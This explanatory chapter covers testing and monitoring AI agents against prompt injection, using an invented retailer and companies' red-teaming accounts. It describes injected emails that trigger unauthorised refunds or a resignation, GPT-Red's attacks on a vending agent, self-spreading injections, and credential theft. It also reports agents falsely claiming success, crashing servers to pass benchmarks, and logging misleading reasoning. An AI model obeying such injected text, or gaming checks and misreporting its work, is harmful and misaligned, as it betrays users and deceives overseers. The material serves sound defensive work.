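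Faults that depend on stored state are easy to miss. In March 2026 Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear its coding agent's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made the agent forgetful. The bug got through code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, partly because it affected only sessions resumed after that long a break.

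### How many runs are enough

Suppose the retailer runs the hostile-email case 100 times and the assistant never requests the refund. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 per cent. This bound is about three divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to 1 per cent takes 300 clean runs.

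An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each of K independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 200 tries give the attacker about an 87 per cent chance. At 3 per cent, which 100 clean runs can barely rule out, the chance is over 99 per cent. To show by testing alone that an attacker has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries, the retailer would need about 11,700 clean runs. A refund limit that doesn't depend on the model would be a better safeguard.

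Comparing two versions takes many runs as well. Say the old version fails 2 per cent of the time and the retailer wants to notice a rise to 5 per cent. A standard approximation for the number of runs per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a two-sided test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The answer is roughly 590 runs per version, with about 12 failures expected from the old version and 30 from the new. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent would take about 3,800 runs per version. The test would still miss one in five real rises of the chosen size.

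The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of cases in a suite. If the retailer tests 50 unrelated cases, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm risk, it has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. It can set a stricter threshold for each case, or rerun the flagged cases before blocking a release.

The cost of regression testing varies widely. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, or 5,000 runs for a suite of 50 scenarios. At $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model, one check of that suite would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs, on simpler tasks, cost $227, or about three cents each.

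Bhardwaj suggests three possible verdicts, pass, fail and inconclusive, so that a team doesn't mistake a lack of evidence for a pass. Sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, cut the number of runs by 78 per cent in Bhardwaj's experiments. The team has to set the stopping rule in advance. If it applies an ordinary significance test after every run and stops at the first alarm, its false alarm rate will be far higher than the test's nominal 5 per cent.

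Another of Bhardwaj's methods compares summaries of whole traces, including which tools the agent used. In one comparison, it detected changes in behaviour 86 per cent of the time, while pass-or-fail counts detected none. Someone still has to judge whether the new behaviour is worse.

### Where the calculations break down

These calculations assume that runs are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that the testers record failures correctly. An average success rate of 1 per cent might mean that one hostile email in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one of these emails at random and sends it 200 times still has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, while one who writes 200 different emails has about an 87 per cent chance that at least one works.

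Real results can differ greatly from the formula. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single try and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 tries. The model was operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. If every try had independently had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6 per cent after about eight tries. The attack probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for such differences by letting the success probability vary from case to case, following a beta distribution, before estimating the risk from many tries.

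The same problem affects comparisons between versions. In Anthropic's test of permitted requests, a single prompt that failed all ten times would account for all of Mythos 5.1's 1.6 per cent shortfall. The retailer's 590 runs should therefore cover many different emails and customers, because repeating one email 590 times measures the failure rate for that email only.

An attacker who rewrites each email after seeing how the assistant handled the last one may also soon succeed much more often than 1 per cent of the time, and no calculation from a fixed set of emails can account for that improvement.

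### Errors in marking

A program can check a payment record, but it is harder to write one that decides whether a reply gives away confidential information or helps an attacker. Simple keyword checks can be badly wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) first counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. By this measure, harmful requests translated into less common languages succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time. The figure was 2.7 per cent when a model judged the replies against written criteria. The researchers reviewed 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

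Many teams use a model as the judge, which introduces different errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares model judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from attack tests. On average, the judges did slightly better than chance, and they tended to overstate how often attacks succeeded.

Judges are also poor at detecting when an agent reports success without having done the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models with several kinds of instructions and, in one condition, the full specification of the correct result. None scored above 0.65 at telling false success from real success, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to treat a long series of tool calls as evidence that the agent had finished, even when none of the calls had changed anything. This is a strong reason to check the payment record directly wherever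 possible.

An upgrade to the judge can be mistaken for a change in the agent. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that grade search results. Under one set of instructions, even a minor update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost 2.3 per cent of the earlier version's capability on individual cases. An error of that size would obscure a 2 per cent failure rate like the retailer's. The retailer should keep the judge fixed while comparing two versions of the assistant, and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

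The test software can also be at fault. If a bug keeps the hostile email from reaching the assistant, the assistant passes. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* recommends building the software so that it cannot record a result for an attack it never delivered. Errors can also make scores too low. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on a research benchmark rose from 42 to 95 per cent after staff fixed faulty tasks and marking and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

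Agents may also pass a test by exploiting a loophole. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. In at least 4.8 per cent of the runs on one security benchmark, the agent succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. They recommend reviewing the transcripts and using AI tools to help find suspicious ones.

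### Why a fixed suite loses value

A suite contains only attacks that somebody has thought of. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. The model is now old, but the experiment shows how misleading a good score against known attacks can be.

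Regression tests check the guard against a known attack only narrowly. Chawla and Koul altered their six fixed tools in 192 small ways and reran the tests they had built from recordings. Tests based on those recordings could not have caught 110 of the alterations, because each recording covers a single input. With the alterations that the tests missed, the tools still blocked the original unsafe action, but they might have let a slightly different attack through.

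Teams can widen a test suite by testing general properties. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to property-based testing, which checks a rule across many generated inputs, and metamorphic testing, which checks whether results relate as expected when the input changes. The retailer could generate thousands of orders and check that no refund exceeds the price paid. It could also run the same complaint with and without a hidden instruction and check that the refund is the same. The paper finds that no comprehensive framework yet handles random variation across prompts, models, tools and memory together.

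A suite also becomes less informative as developers work on the system. If they adjust the prompt and the filters until the system resists all 50 hostile emails, the pass rate partly measures how well they fitted the system to those 50 emails. Training a model on the emails has the same effect, and if the emails are public, a provider may do this without the retailer knowing. Old cases can become too easy. Anthropic dropped one cybersecurity benchmark from its September 2026 system card because its models had reached the top of the scale.

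The old cases are still worth keeping, since a later change can bring back an old fault. *RADE* recommends running a fresh set alongside the permanent one. The retailer could have its red team, or an automated attacker, write new emails for each release and keep them from the developers until the test is over. Once the developers have fixed the faults those emails expose, the retailer can add the emails to the permanent suite.

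## How continuous monitoring works and what it can detect

A regression suite tests the assistant against emails that the retailer's staff wrote. Once the assistant is live, it receives emails from strangers, and the retailer has to use its records to find out whether an attack has succeeded. Continuous monitoring means collecting these records, which engineers call telemetry, searching them for signs of misuse, and acting on the findings.

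### What each version of the assistant needs to record

For the plain chatbot, the retailer needs to log every message and reply, along with the time and the versions of the model and the system prompt. These logs are enough to find out whether the chatbot leaked its instructions or promised someone a refund.

The retailer also needs a record of what the retrieval assistant looked up. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common telemetry formats that different monitoring products can read. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes fields for the search text, the data source, and each retrieved document's identifier and relevance score. If a mailbox search brings up a hostile email that arrived on Monday, and the assistant gives a strange reply on Thursday, the identifier links the reply to the email. The retailer has to keep a copy of the email, because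 the identifier is little use once someone has deleted the original.

When the assistant can issue refunds, the trace has to include the arguments and result of each tool call, because an entry showing only that the refund tool ran successfully looks the same for an honest refund and a theft. The retailer also needs to know which agent made the call, whose permissions it used and who approved it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's name, identifier, version and conversation. The fields for agents and tool calls don't include an approval or the customer the agent was acting for, so the retailer would have to add both. OpenTelemetry still classed the agent conventions as in development in April 2026.

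If the retailer uses several agents, it needs to log the delegation chain: which agent asked which other agent to do what, and on whose authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend a unified audit log for all exchanges between agents. Without one, the support agent's log shows a conversation, the billing agent's log shows a refund, and an investigator has to match them by time. If the agents pass a task identifier with every request, the investigator can use it to link the two records.

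*After AI Reaches Production*, a practitioner's column in SecurityWeek, recommends collecting telemetry from the AI layer, APIs, and the application, and sending it to the systems the security team already uses. An analyst who notices a suspicious login to an employee's account could then check whether that account had approved any refunds.

### One refund request in the trace

Suppose the multi-agent version is handling a customer's question about a late parcel. Its mailbox search returns the hostile email, which contains a request to refund another customer's order. The retailer has not yet limited refunds to orders placed by the customer whose case is open.

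| Step | What the trace records |
|---|---|
| Customer asks about the parcel | The message, the customer's login and the task identifier |
| Support agent searches the mailbox | The search text and the identifiers of three emails, including the hostile one |
| Support agent asks the billing agent for a refund | Both agents' identities, the order number, $45 and a new destination account |
| Policy service checks the request | The rule it applied and its decision to allow the refund without human approval |
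| Billing agent calls the refund tool | The order, amount, destination and credential |
| Payment service responds | The transaction number and time |

The payment log alone would show a $45 refund, under the $50 limit, from an agent with a valid credential. The full trace shows that the chat belongs to one customer and the order to another. The mailbox search also suggests where the request came from.

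The trace shows the order of events but does not prove that the email caused the refund. The investigator can test this by running the same case many times with and without the email. The agent's written reasoning may help, but *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) points out that a compromised agent can record misleading reasons. The paper's method keeps the logs in a separate environment where agents can add entries but cannot read or change old ones. An agent can still add a false entry, so the retailer should compare the agent's record with the payment service's own log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this kind of cross-checking, partly because tools may act outside the part of the system that the monitor covers.

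### Privacy, storage and retention

The trace now contains a customer's complaint, address and payment details, so it needs protecting too. Restricting who can search the order database doesn't protect a copy of the order in the logs. In their survey of weaknesses across LLM systems, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list logs and telemetry among the places from which private data can leak, each of which needs its own protection. They also count insiders with access to logs as potential attackers.

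OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default, for reasons of privacy and cost. Recording tool arguments and results is also optional. A retailer that leaves such defaults unchanged may therefore know, after a fraud, that the refund tool ran but not how much money it sent or where. For live systems that handle sensitive data or produce a lot of telemetry, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace. The retailer could then let analysts see amounts and decisions routinely, but open a customer's messages only during an investigation.

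Traces can be large because software often resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. If each of a million daily model calls has 100 kilobytes of input, storing every input takes 100 gigabytes a day, or 9 terabytes over 90 days. Storing each email once and referring to it by identifier removes much of the repetition. Keeping a random tenth of the traces would also save money, but the retailer would have only a one-in-ten chance of having the trace of any particular theft. It is safer to keep every action that changes something and sample the rest.

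Deciding how long to keep records is harder. If a hostile email left a false note in the assistant's memory four months before anyone used the note, 90 days of logs won't show where it came from. But keeping logs longer leaves more personal data for a thief to find. One compromise is to delete most message text after 90 days but keep identities, tool calls, approvals and changes to memory for a year.

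### Rules, baselines and a second model

Searching a trace with fixed rules takes the least compute. A rule can flag a refund on an order outside the current case, or more than three refunds to one account in a day. Some rules match sequences of events. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is sensitive data entering an agent's input, followed later in the same trace by a transfer out of the system. An analyst can see why a rule fired, but rules catch only behavior that someone thought to describe in advance.

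Anomaly detection compares current behaviour with a baseline. If the billing agent normally pays about 200 refunds a day and has paid 900 by noon, something has probably changed, but the cause may be an attack, a faulty batch of kettles or a rise in returns after Christmas. A new model can also change the agent's behaviour, so the retailer may need to rebuild the baseline after an upgrade. An attacker who stays within the normal pattern may not trigger an alert.

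A second model can read the trace and judge whether an action makes sense for the task. It might flag a refund that nobody in the conversation asked for, even if no rule covers the case. Running it costs more than checking a rule, and it can make mistakes or be misled by the same hostile text as the first model.

Developers disagree about how much the second model should be shown. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither the agent's justification for a bad action nor hostile text in a web page can sway it. But the checker also can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up. Zhang and colleagues instead give their auditing model the agent's recorded reasoning,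 messages from other agents and shortened tool results, because any of these may contain the cause of an action.

The same question arises when one agent passes work to another. The billing agent can mistake a request from the support agent for an instruction from an authorised user. Anthropic therefore checks a task when an agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still visible, and reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first.

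### How well monitors perform in tests

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for models that act as monitors, uses two basic measures. The miss rate is the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless behaviour that it flags. Both are needed because a useless monitor that flags everything would still have a miss rate of zero.

Anthropic's checker shows how reducing false alarms can increase misses. A quick yes-or-no filter flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, and missed 6.6 per cent of a separate set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When a slower stage re-examined everything the filter had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4 per cent but misses rose to 17 per cent. Because the set of unauthorised actions contained only 52 examples, the true miss rate for the two stages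 together could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A retailer's checker could make the same mistake with a customer who writes "please just sort this out".

People who approve actions one at a time may catch far fewer dangerous ones than an automated checker does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. They rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing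 of their own at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a company's staff. The decline over a session still supports the official advice to save human approval for rare and serious actions.

To save money, Zhang and colleagues use rules to decide which actions a second model reads. They tested this on 149 recorded runs of agents doing office tasks, 81 of them unsafe. When the model read every action, it caught 81.5 per cent of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8 per cent of the safe ones. When rules chose the actions, it caught 72.8 per cent, wrongly flagged 5.9 per cent and used 69 per cent fewer tokens. The researchers examined ten unsafe runs that the model caught only when it read every action. In five, the rules had not selected the crucial action. In the other five, the model read it but judged the run too leniently.

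These results are less certain than they look. The auditing model sometimes refused to process traces containing harmful content, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Without the refusals, the cheaper method would have caught at least 55.6 per cent. The false-alarm rate also varied, reaching 24.2 per cent on another set of recorded runs. A company would need to measure that rate on its own traffic before deciding how many analysts to hire.

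### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the retailer's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector catches 95 per cent of the malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest.

Real alerts = 0.95 × 100 = 95

False alerts = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

The security operations centre (SOC) receives about 5,100 alerts a day, of which under 2 per cent are real. Checking them at five minutes each takes about 425 hours, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of more than 50 analysts. Catching every malicious action would add only five real alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one harmless action in 10,500.

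Monitoring methods can look better in tests than in live use because unsafe runs are rarer in live use. This is called the base-rate problem. More than half the runs in Zhang and colleagues' test were unsafe, so about 94 per cent of the alerts from their cheaper method were correct. If only one run in 1,000 were unsafe, about 1 per cent of the alerts would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

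The retailer can greatly reduce the workload by limiting what its agents can do. Suppose permissions are narrow enough that only 20,000 of the million daily actions can move money, change an address or send data outside the company, and that 80 of the malicious actions are among them. If the SOC applies the same detector to only these 20,000, it gets 76 real alerts and about 100 false ones. Checking all of them takes under 15 hours a day. The other 20 malicious actions produce no alerts, which is acceptable only if the permissions make them harmless. An order lookup that can reveal any customer's address would have to stay on the list of risky actions.

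Analysts can then rank the remaining alerts by consequence. A simple way is to multiply the chance that an alert is real by the money at stake. An alert with a 5 per cent chance of being real and $2,000 at stake has an expected loss of $100, so it ranks above one with a 50 per cent chance and $20 at stake. The retailer should group related alerts before ranking them. Otherwise 100 refunds of $20 to the same account will appear at the bottom of the queue as 100 small problems. Analysts should rank leaks of personal data too, although any dollar value they assign will be a rough guess.

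How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens next. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4 per cent, a million harmless actions would produce 4,000 false alarms. Anthropic's software returns most blocked actions to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so nobody in a SOC has to read them. That works well for a coding agent that can choose a safer command, but it would work less well if the checker kept blocking a refund owed to a customer.

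### When misuse leaves a normal-looking log

In one hypothetical scenario from the six agencies, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. Because a trusted agent carried out every action, the audit logs "appear legitimate" and the organisation takes longer to notice the attack.

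Suppose the log shows that the procurement agent changed a vendor's bank details at 10:14 and approved an invoice at 10:20. The identity is genuine, the credential is valid and the agent has permission to do both, so a rule for detecting unauthorised access would not flag either action. Anomaly detection may also miss them because paying vendors is the agent's daily work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection systems tuned to normal behaviour can miss an attacker who uses a trusted identity until a clear anomaly appears.

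The organisation needs information from outside that log entry to detect the fraud. A trace of the agent's inputs might show that the new bank details came from the compromised tool rather than the vendor. A rule could compare each change with a separate vendor register, or hold the first payment to a new account until an employee phones the vendor on a known number. These checks work without judging whether the agent seems suspicious.

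Some misuse can't be identified reliably from a single trace, even a complete one. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves this for rules about what an agent may use information for. Suppose the retailer's delivery agent can read a customer's complaint history and send instructions to a courier, and it tells the courier to call after six. The instruction might come from the customer's delivery preferences, which is fine, or from a private note about hospital appointments, which the agent should not use for this purpose. One way to find out is to rerun the task without the private note and see whether the instruction changes.

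According to *Local Allow, Global Deny*, a better monitor of single traces won't solve this. A company can review the false alarms, audit samples from different contexts afterwards, or compare runs as they happen. It can also prevent the problem by writing the courier's instruction from delivery data alone. Doing so takes an extra run and loses anything useful the other data would have added.

### Recording an action and stopping it

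Monitoring can stop a fraudulent refund only if the check runs before the payment and the software waits for the result. Zhang and colleagues' auditor and Anthropic's checker both work this way. Many ordinary monitoring systems analyse logs after the event, which is cheaper and doesn't slow the agent down, but they can detect the fraud only after the money has been sent.

Customers can wait a few seconds for a refund, but a wait at every order lookup would make the assistant tedious to use. Anthropic lets its coding agent read files and edit those inside the current project without calling the checker, but checks actions such as running commands or contacting outside services. The retailer could likewise skip the check for lookups and run it for refunds. To protect private data, it would check any message that leaves the company, though by then the agent has already read the data. If a payment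 can wait until the next day, holding it allows time for slower methods, including human review.

A monitor can correctly flag a harmful conversation but do it at the wrong time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations. They checked whether each monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal, because a later flag can't prevent the harm and an earlier one may interrupt legitimate work. They also limited false alarms to 10 per cent of harmless conversations. When the harm was spread over several requests, most set-ups were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones but poor at locating the harm, and they usually flagged it too early.

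Pramod and colleagues also found that monitors did better across different kinds of attack when they judged what the agent was doing rather than how harmful the conversation sounded. But even these monitors often flagged conversations in which the agent was about to refuse. Models wrote the conversations and simulated the tools, and the researchers caution that good results in these tests don't show how well a monitor would work against a determined attacker. A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would also be far too high for the retailer's million daily actions.

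### From alert to regression test

According to SecurityWeek's column, companies often forget to build a way to act on a finding, and notice only when they need to stop something. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring and alerts, along with ways to interrupt or halt agents. The retailer has to build and rehearse these ways of stopping an agent before an incident.

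Suppose a rule flags the $45 refund a minute after the payment. The alert should give the analyst the amount, the destination, the two customers involved and a link to the trace. While the analyst reads it, the software can automatically pause the billing agent's refund tool. Customers can still ask about parcels, but the analyst may need to stop the whole assistant if the hostile email could affect other tools. Similarly, the software that runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically hands control to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there, it ends the session.

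Next, the SOC revokes the billing agent's credential, which may still work after the agent has stopped. The team also cancels any queued refunds and any authority the agent has passed to other agents.

Then the team tries to reverse the damage. It can cancel a refund that the retailer is still holding, or restore a delivery address before the parcel leaves the warehouse. Once the money has reached a stranger's account, recovery depends on the bank and may fail. Nobody can reverse a leak of customer data, so the retailer has to work out whose data leaked and deal with the consequences.

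Starting from the trace, the retailer searches for every other task in which the same email reached a model, and checks whether any agent saved the email's contents to memory. It also suspends scheduled deletion of the relevant records. Zhang and colleagues' system helps by saving an incident report with the auditor's explanation and the entries it cited. Because a model wrote the explanation, the investigators still need to check it against the payment records.

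After the developers tie each refund to the open case, they turn the incident into a regression test, replacing the real names and addresses in the trace with invented ones. They also add a test for the detector, which should flag the original sequence but not a similar legitimate refund. If an analyst later loosens the detection rule to reduce false alarms, this test will show whether the rule still catches the original fraud.

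## How companies describe their own security work

The retailer is invented, but several real companies have described how they find weaknesses in AI systems, who fixes them and what changes afterwards. Their accounts describe daily work in more detail than official guidance does. But each company chose what to include, and most sell AI or security products.

### Hardening the Atlas browser agent

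In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The agent views pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to email, a bank and shops. Any page or message it reads could contain an indirect prompt injection. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that the launch announcement gave few details on this risk and mostly referred readers to a document about an earlier product.

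Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company searches for such attacks. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the browser agent using reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts and strengthens whatever led to success. The attacker model drafts an injection, such as a hostile email, and sends it to a simulator. The simulator predicts how the browser agent would respond and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses the trace to revise the injection, and repeats this process several times before choosing a final version.

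A trace that includes the agent's reasoning helps the attacker model much more than a pass-or-fail result alone. It might show that the agent identified one sentence as suspicious. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker model has an advantage over real attackers. The company hopes to use that advantage to find new attacks before they do.

Reinforcement learning suits this work because a harmful task such as a bank transfer takes many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it succeeded. In earlier research, OpenAI noted that automated attackers often repeated known tricks or invented new ones that failed. The Atlas attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. Some of its attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

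OpenAI shows one of these attacks in detail. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the instructions as genuine and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

When the attacker finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI retrains the agent, focusing on the attacks it currently fails against. OpenAI wants the agent to ignore the hostile instruction and carry on with the user's task. One round of retraining produced a new model, which all Atlas users had by the time the company published its account. Engineers also look through the attack traces for weaknesses in the safeguards around the model, including monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's input.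 The December update also strengthened some of these safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't say which.

Real attacks can go into the same cycle. OpenAI looks for attempted attacks across its products, and can imitate the techniques it finds and use them to improve its defences. It gives no example, so it is unclear how much of the work starts with real attackers.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Fortune (2025) reported this alongside research from Brave, which makes a competing browser, warning that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where they can, give it narrow instructions and read confirmation requests carefully. Reading confirmation requests is probably the least reliable of these precautions, since Anthropic's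 paid testers rarely rejected a dangerous command.

OpenAI published no attack success rates for Atlas from before or after the retraining, so readers can't tell how much the update helped.

### A stronger attacker in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, includes some rates. GPT-Red is a more powerful attacker that OpenAI trained at the same time as a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing real failures, and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so refusing everything would not earn them a reward. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.3, and keeps GPT-Red in-house.

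An early version of GPT-Red found that models readily obeyed text written to look like their own reasoning, the kind of confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. The trick worked over 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and under 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so this figure is a poor guide to how well the model would resist attackers that use different methods.

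GPT-Red also attacked a working business, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an agent from Andon Labs. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published. This is worrying for the retailer because practising on a good simulation was enough to prepare GPT-Red to attack the real system.

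OpenAI and Anthropic have made apparently conflicting statements about whether people or models are better attackers. In late 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. In OpenAI's test, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, and human red teamers in 13 per cent. Models improved considerably in the months between the two statements. The scenarios also specified what the attacker controlled and wanted to achieve, and people may still be better at noticing attack routes that nobody has listed.

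In September, GPT-Red found prompt injections that spread. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that agents in a simulation copied the hostile text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and said its response was to train future models against the behaviour. Outside commentators wanted companies to limit which agents can write and send things.

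### Limiting the damage when an attack works

OpenAI had already accepted part of that argument in March 2026, in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, which assumes that some attacks will succeed. The most effective attacks now resemble con artists' lies. One email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and asked for an employee's details to be submitted to a "compliance validation system". It worked half the time in testing. Filters usually miss such messages because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context needed to judge it.

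OpenAI compares the agent to a human support worker whose employer caps refunds because customers will sometimes lie. In ChatGPT, a control called Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers page visits in Atlas and searches in Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent.

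A month earlier, OpenAI had introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for users at higher risk and "Elevated Risk" labels for certain features, including some in Atlas. According to OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels*, some features with network access bring risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address.

Anthropic has said more about its own mistakes. Its *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, says that its coding agent, Claude Code, first asked developers for permission before every file change, command or network connection. Users approved about 93 per cent of the requests and soon paid less attention to them, so the company added a sandbox in which the agent can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84 per cent.

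Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office workers, needed stricter limits because most of its users can't judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic first put the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the part that manages the conversation out of the virtual machine but kept running code inside it.

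Four problems got past these designs.

| What went wrong | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code could run a command from a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder | Outside reports, mid-2025 to January 2026 | Claude Code reads project settings only after the user agrees |
| An employee pasted in a prompt from a phishing email, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside server | Internal red-team exercise, February 2026 | Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access could stop this |
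| A hostile file made Cowork upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account | Outside report | A new proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token |
| Customers' security software could not see inside Cowork's virtual machine | Questions from customers' security teams | Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but cannot watch live |

In the phishing exercise, Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are meant to detect actions that the user didn't ask for, but here the user had pasted in the request. When staff discussed the prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, somebody noticed that some internal agents read Slack, so they added a marker to the thread that would show if an agent had read it.

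The upload attack worked because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, and those servers accept file uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permission to use everything available there. If the retailer let its agent contact an email provider, the agent could probably email anyone.

The standard isolation software did not fail in any of these cases. The part that failed in the upload attack was a network proxy that Anthropic had built itself, which is a good reason for a smaller company to prefer widely used components.

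### A separate AI red team or one security team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had run over 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). SC Media reports in *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* that apps and features made up 45 per cent of the products, models 24 per cent, and plugins and AI assistants the rest. The team starts with a harm that would matter, such as a leak of private data, and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Once the team has found a weakness, the product teams develop the fix.

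The main argument for specialists is that they can investigate dangers that nobody has written a test for. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe connecting a model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish. The team also brings in outside experts when neither its own staff nor a model can judge whether an answer on a subject such as medicine is dangerous. Because the specialists see many products, they can take an attack that worked on one product and try it on others.

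Microsoft acknowledges some drawbacks of a separate red team. Its *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) notes that lessons tend to stay in the reports on individual products. By the time the red team finds a basic design mistake, engineers have built most of the system and have to redo parts of it.

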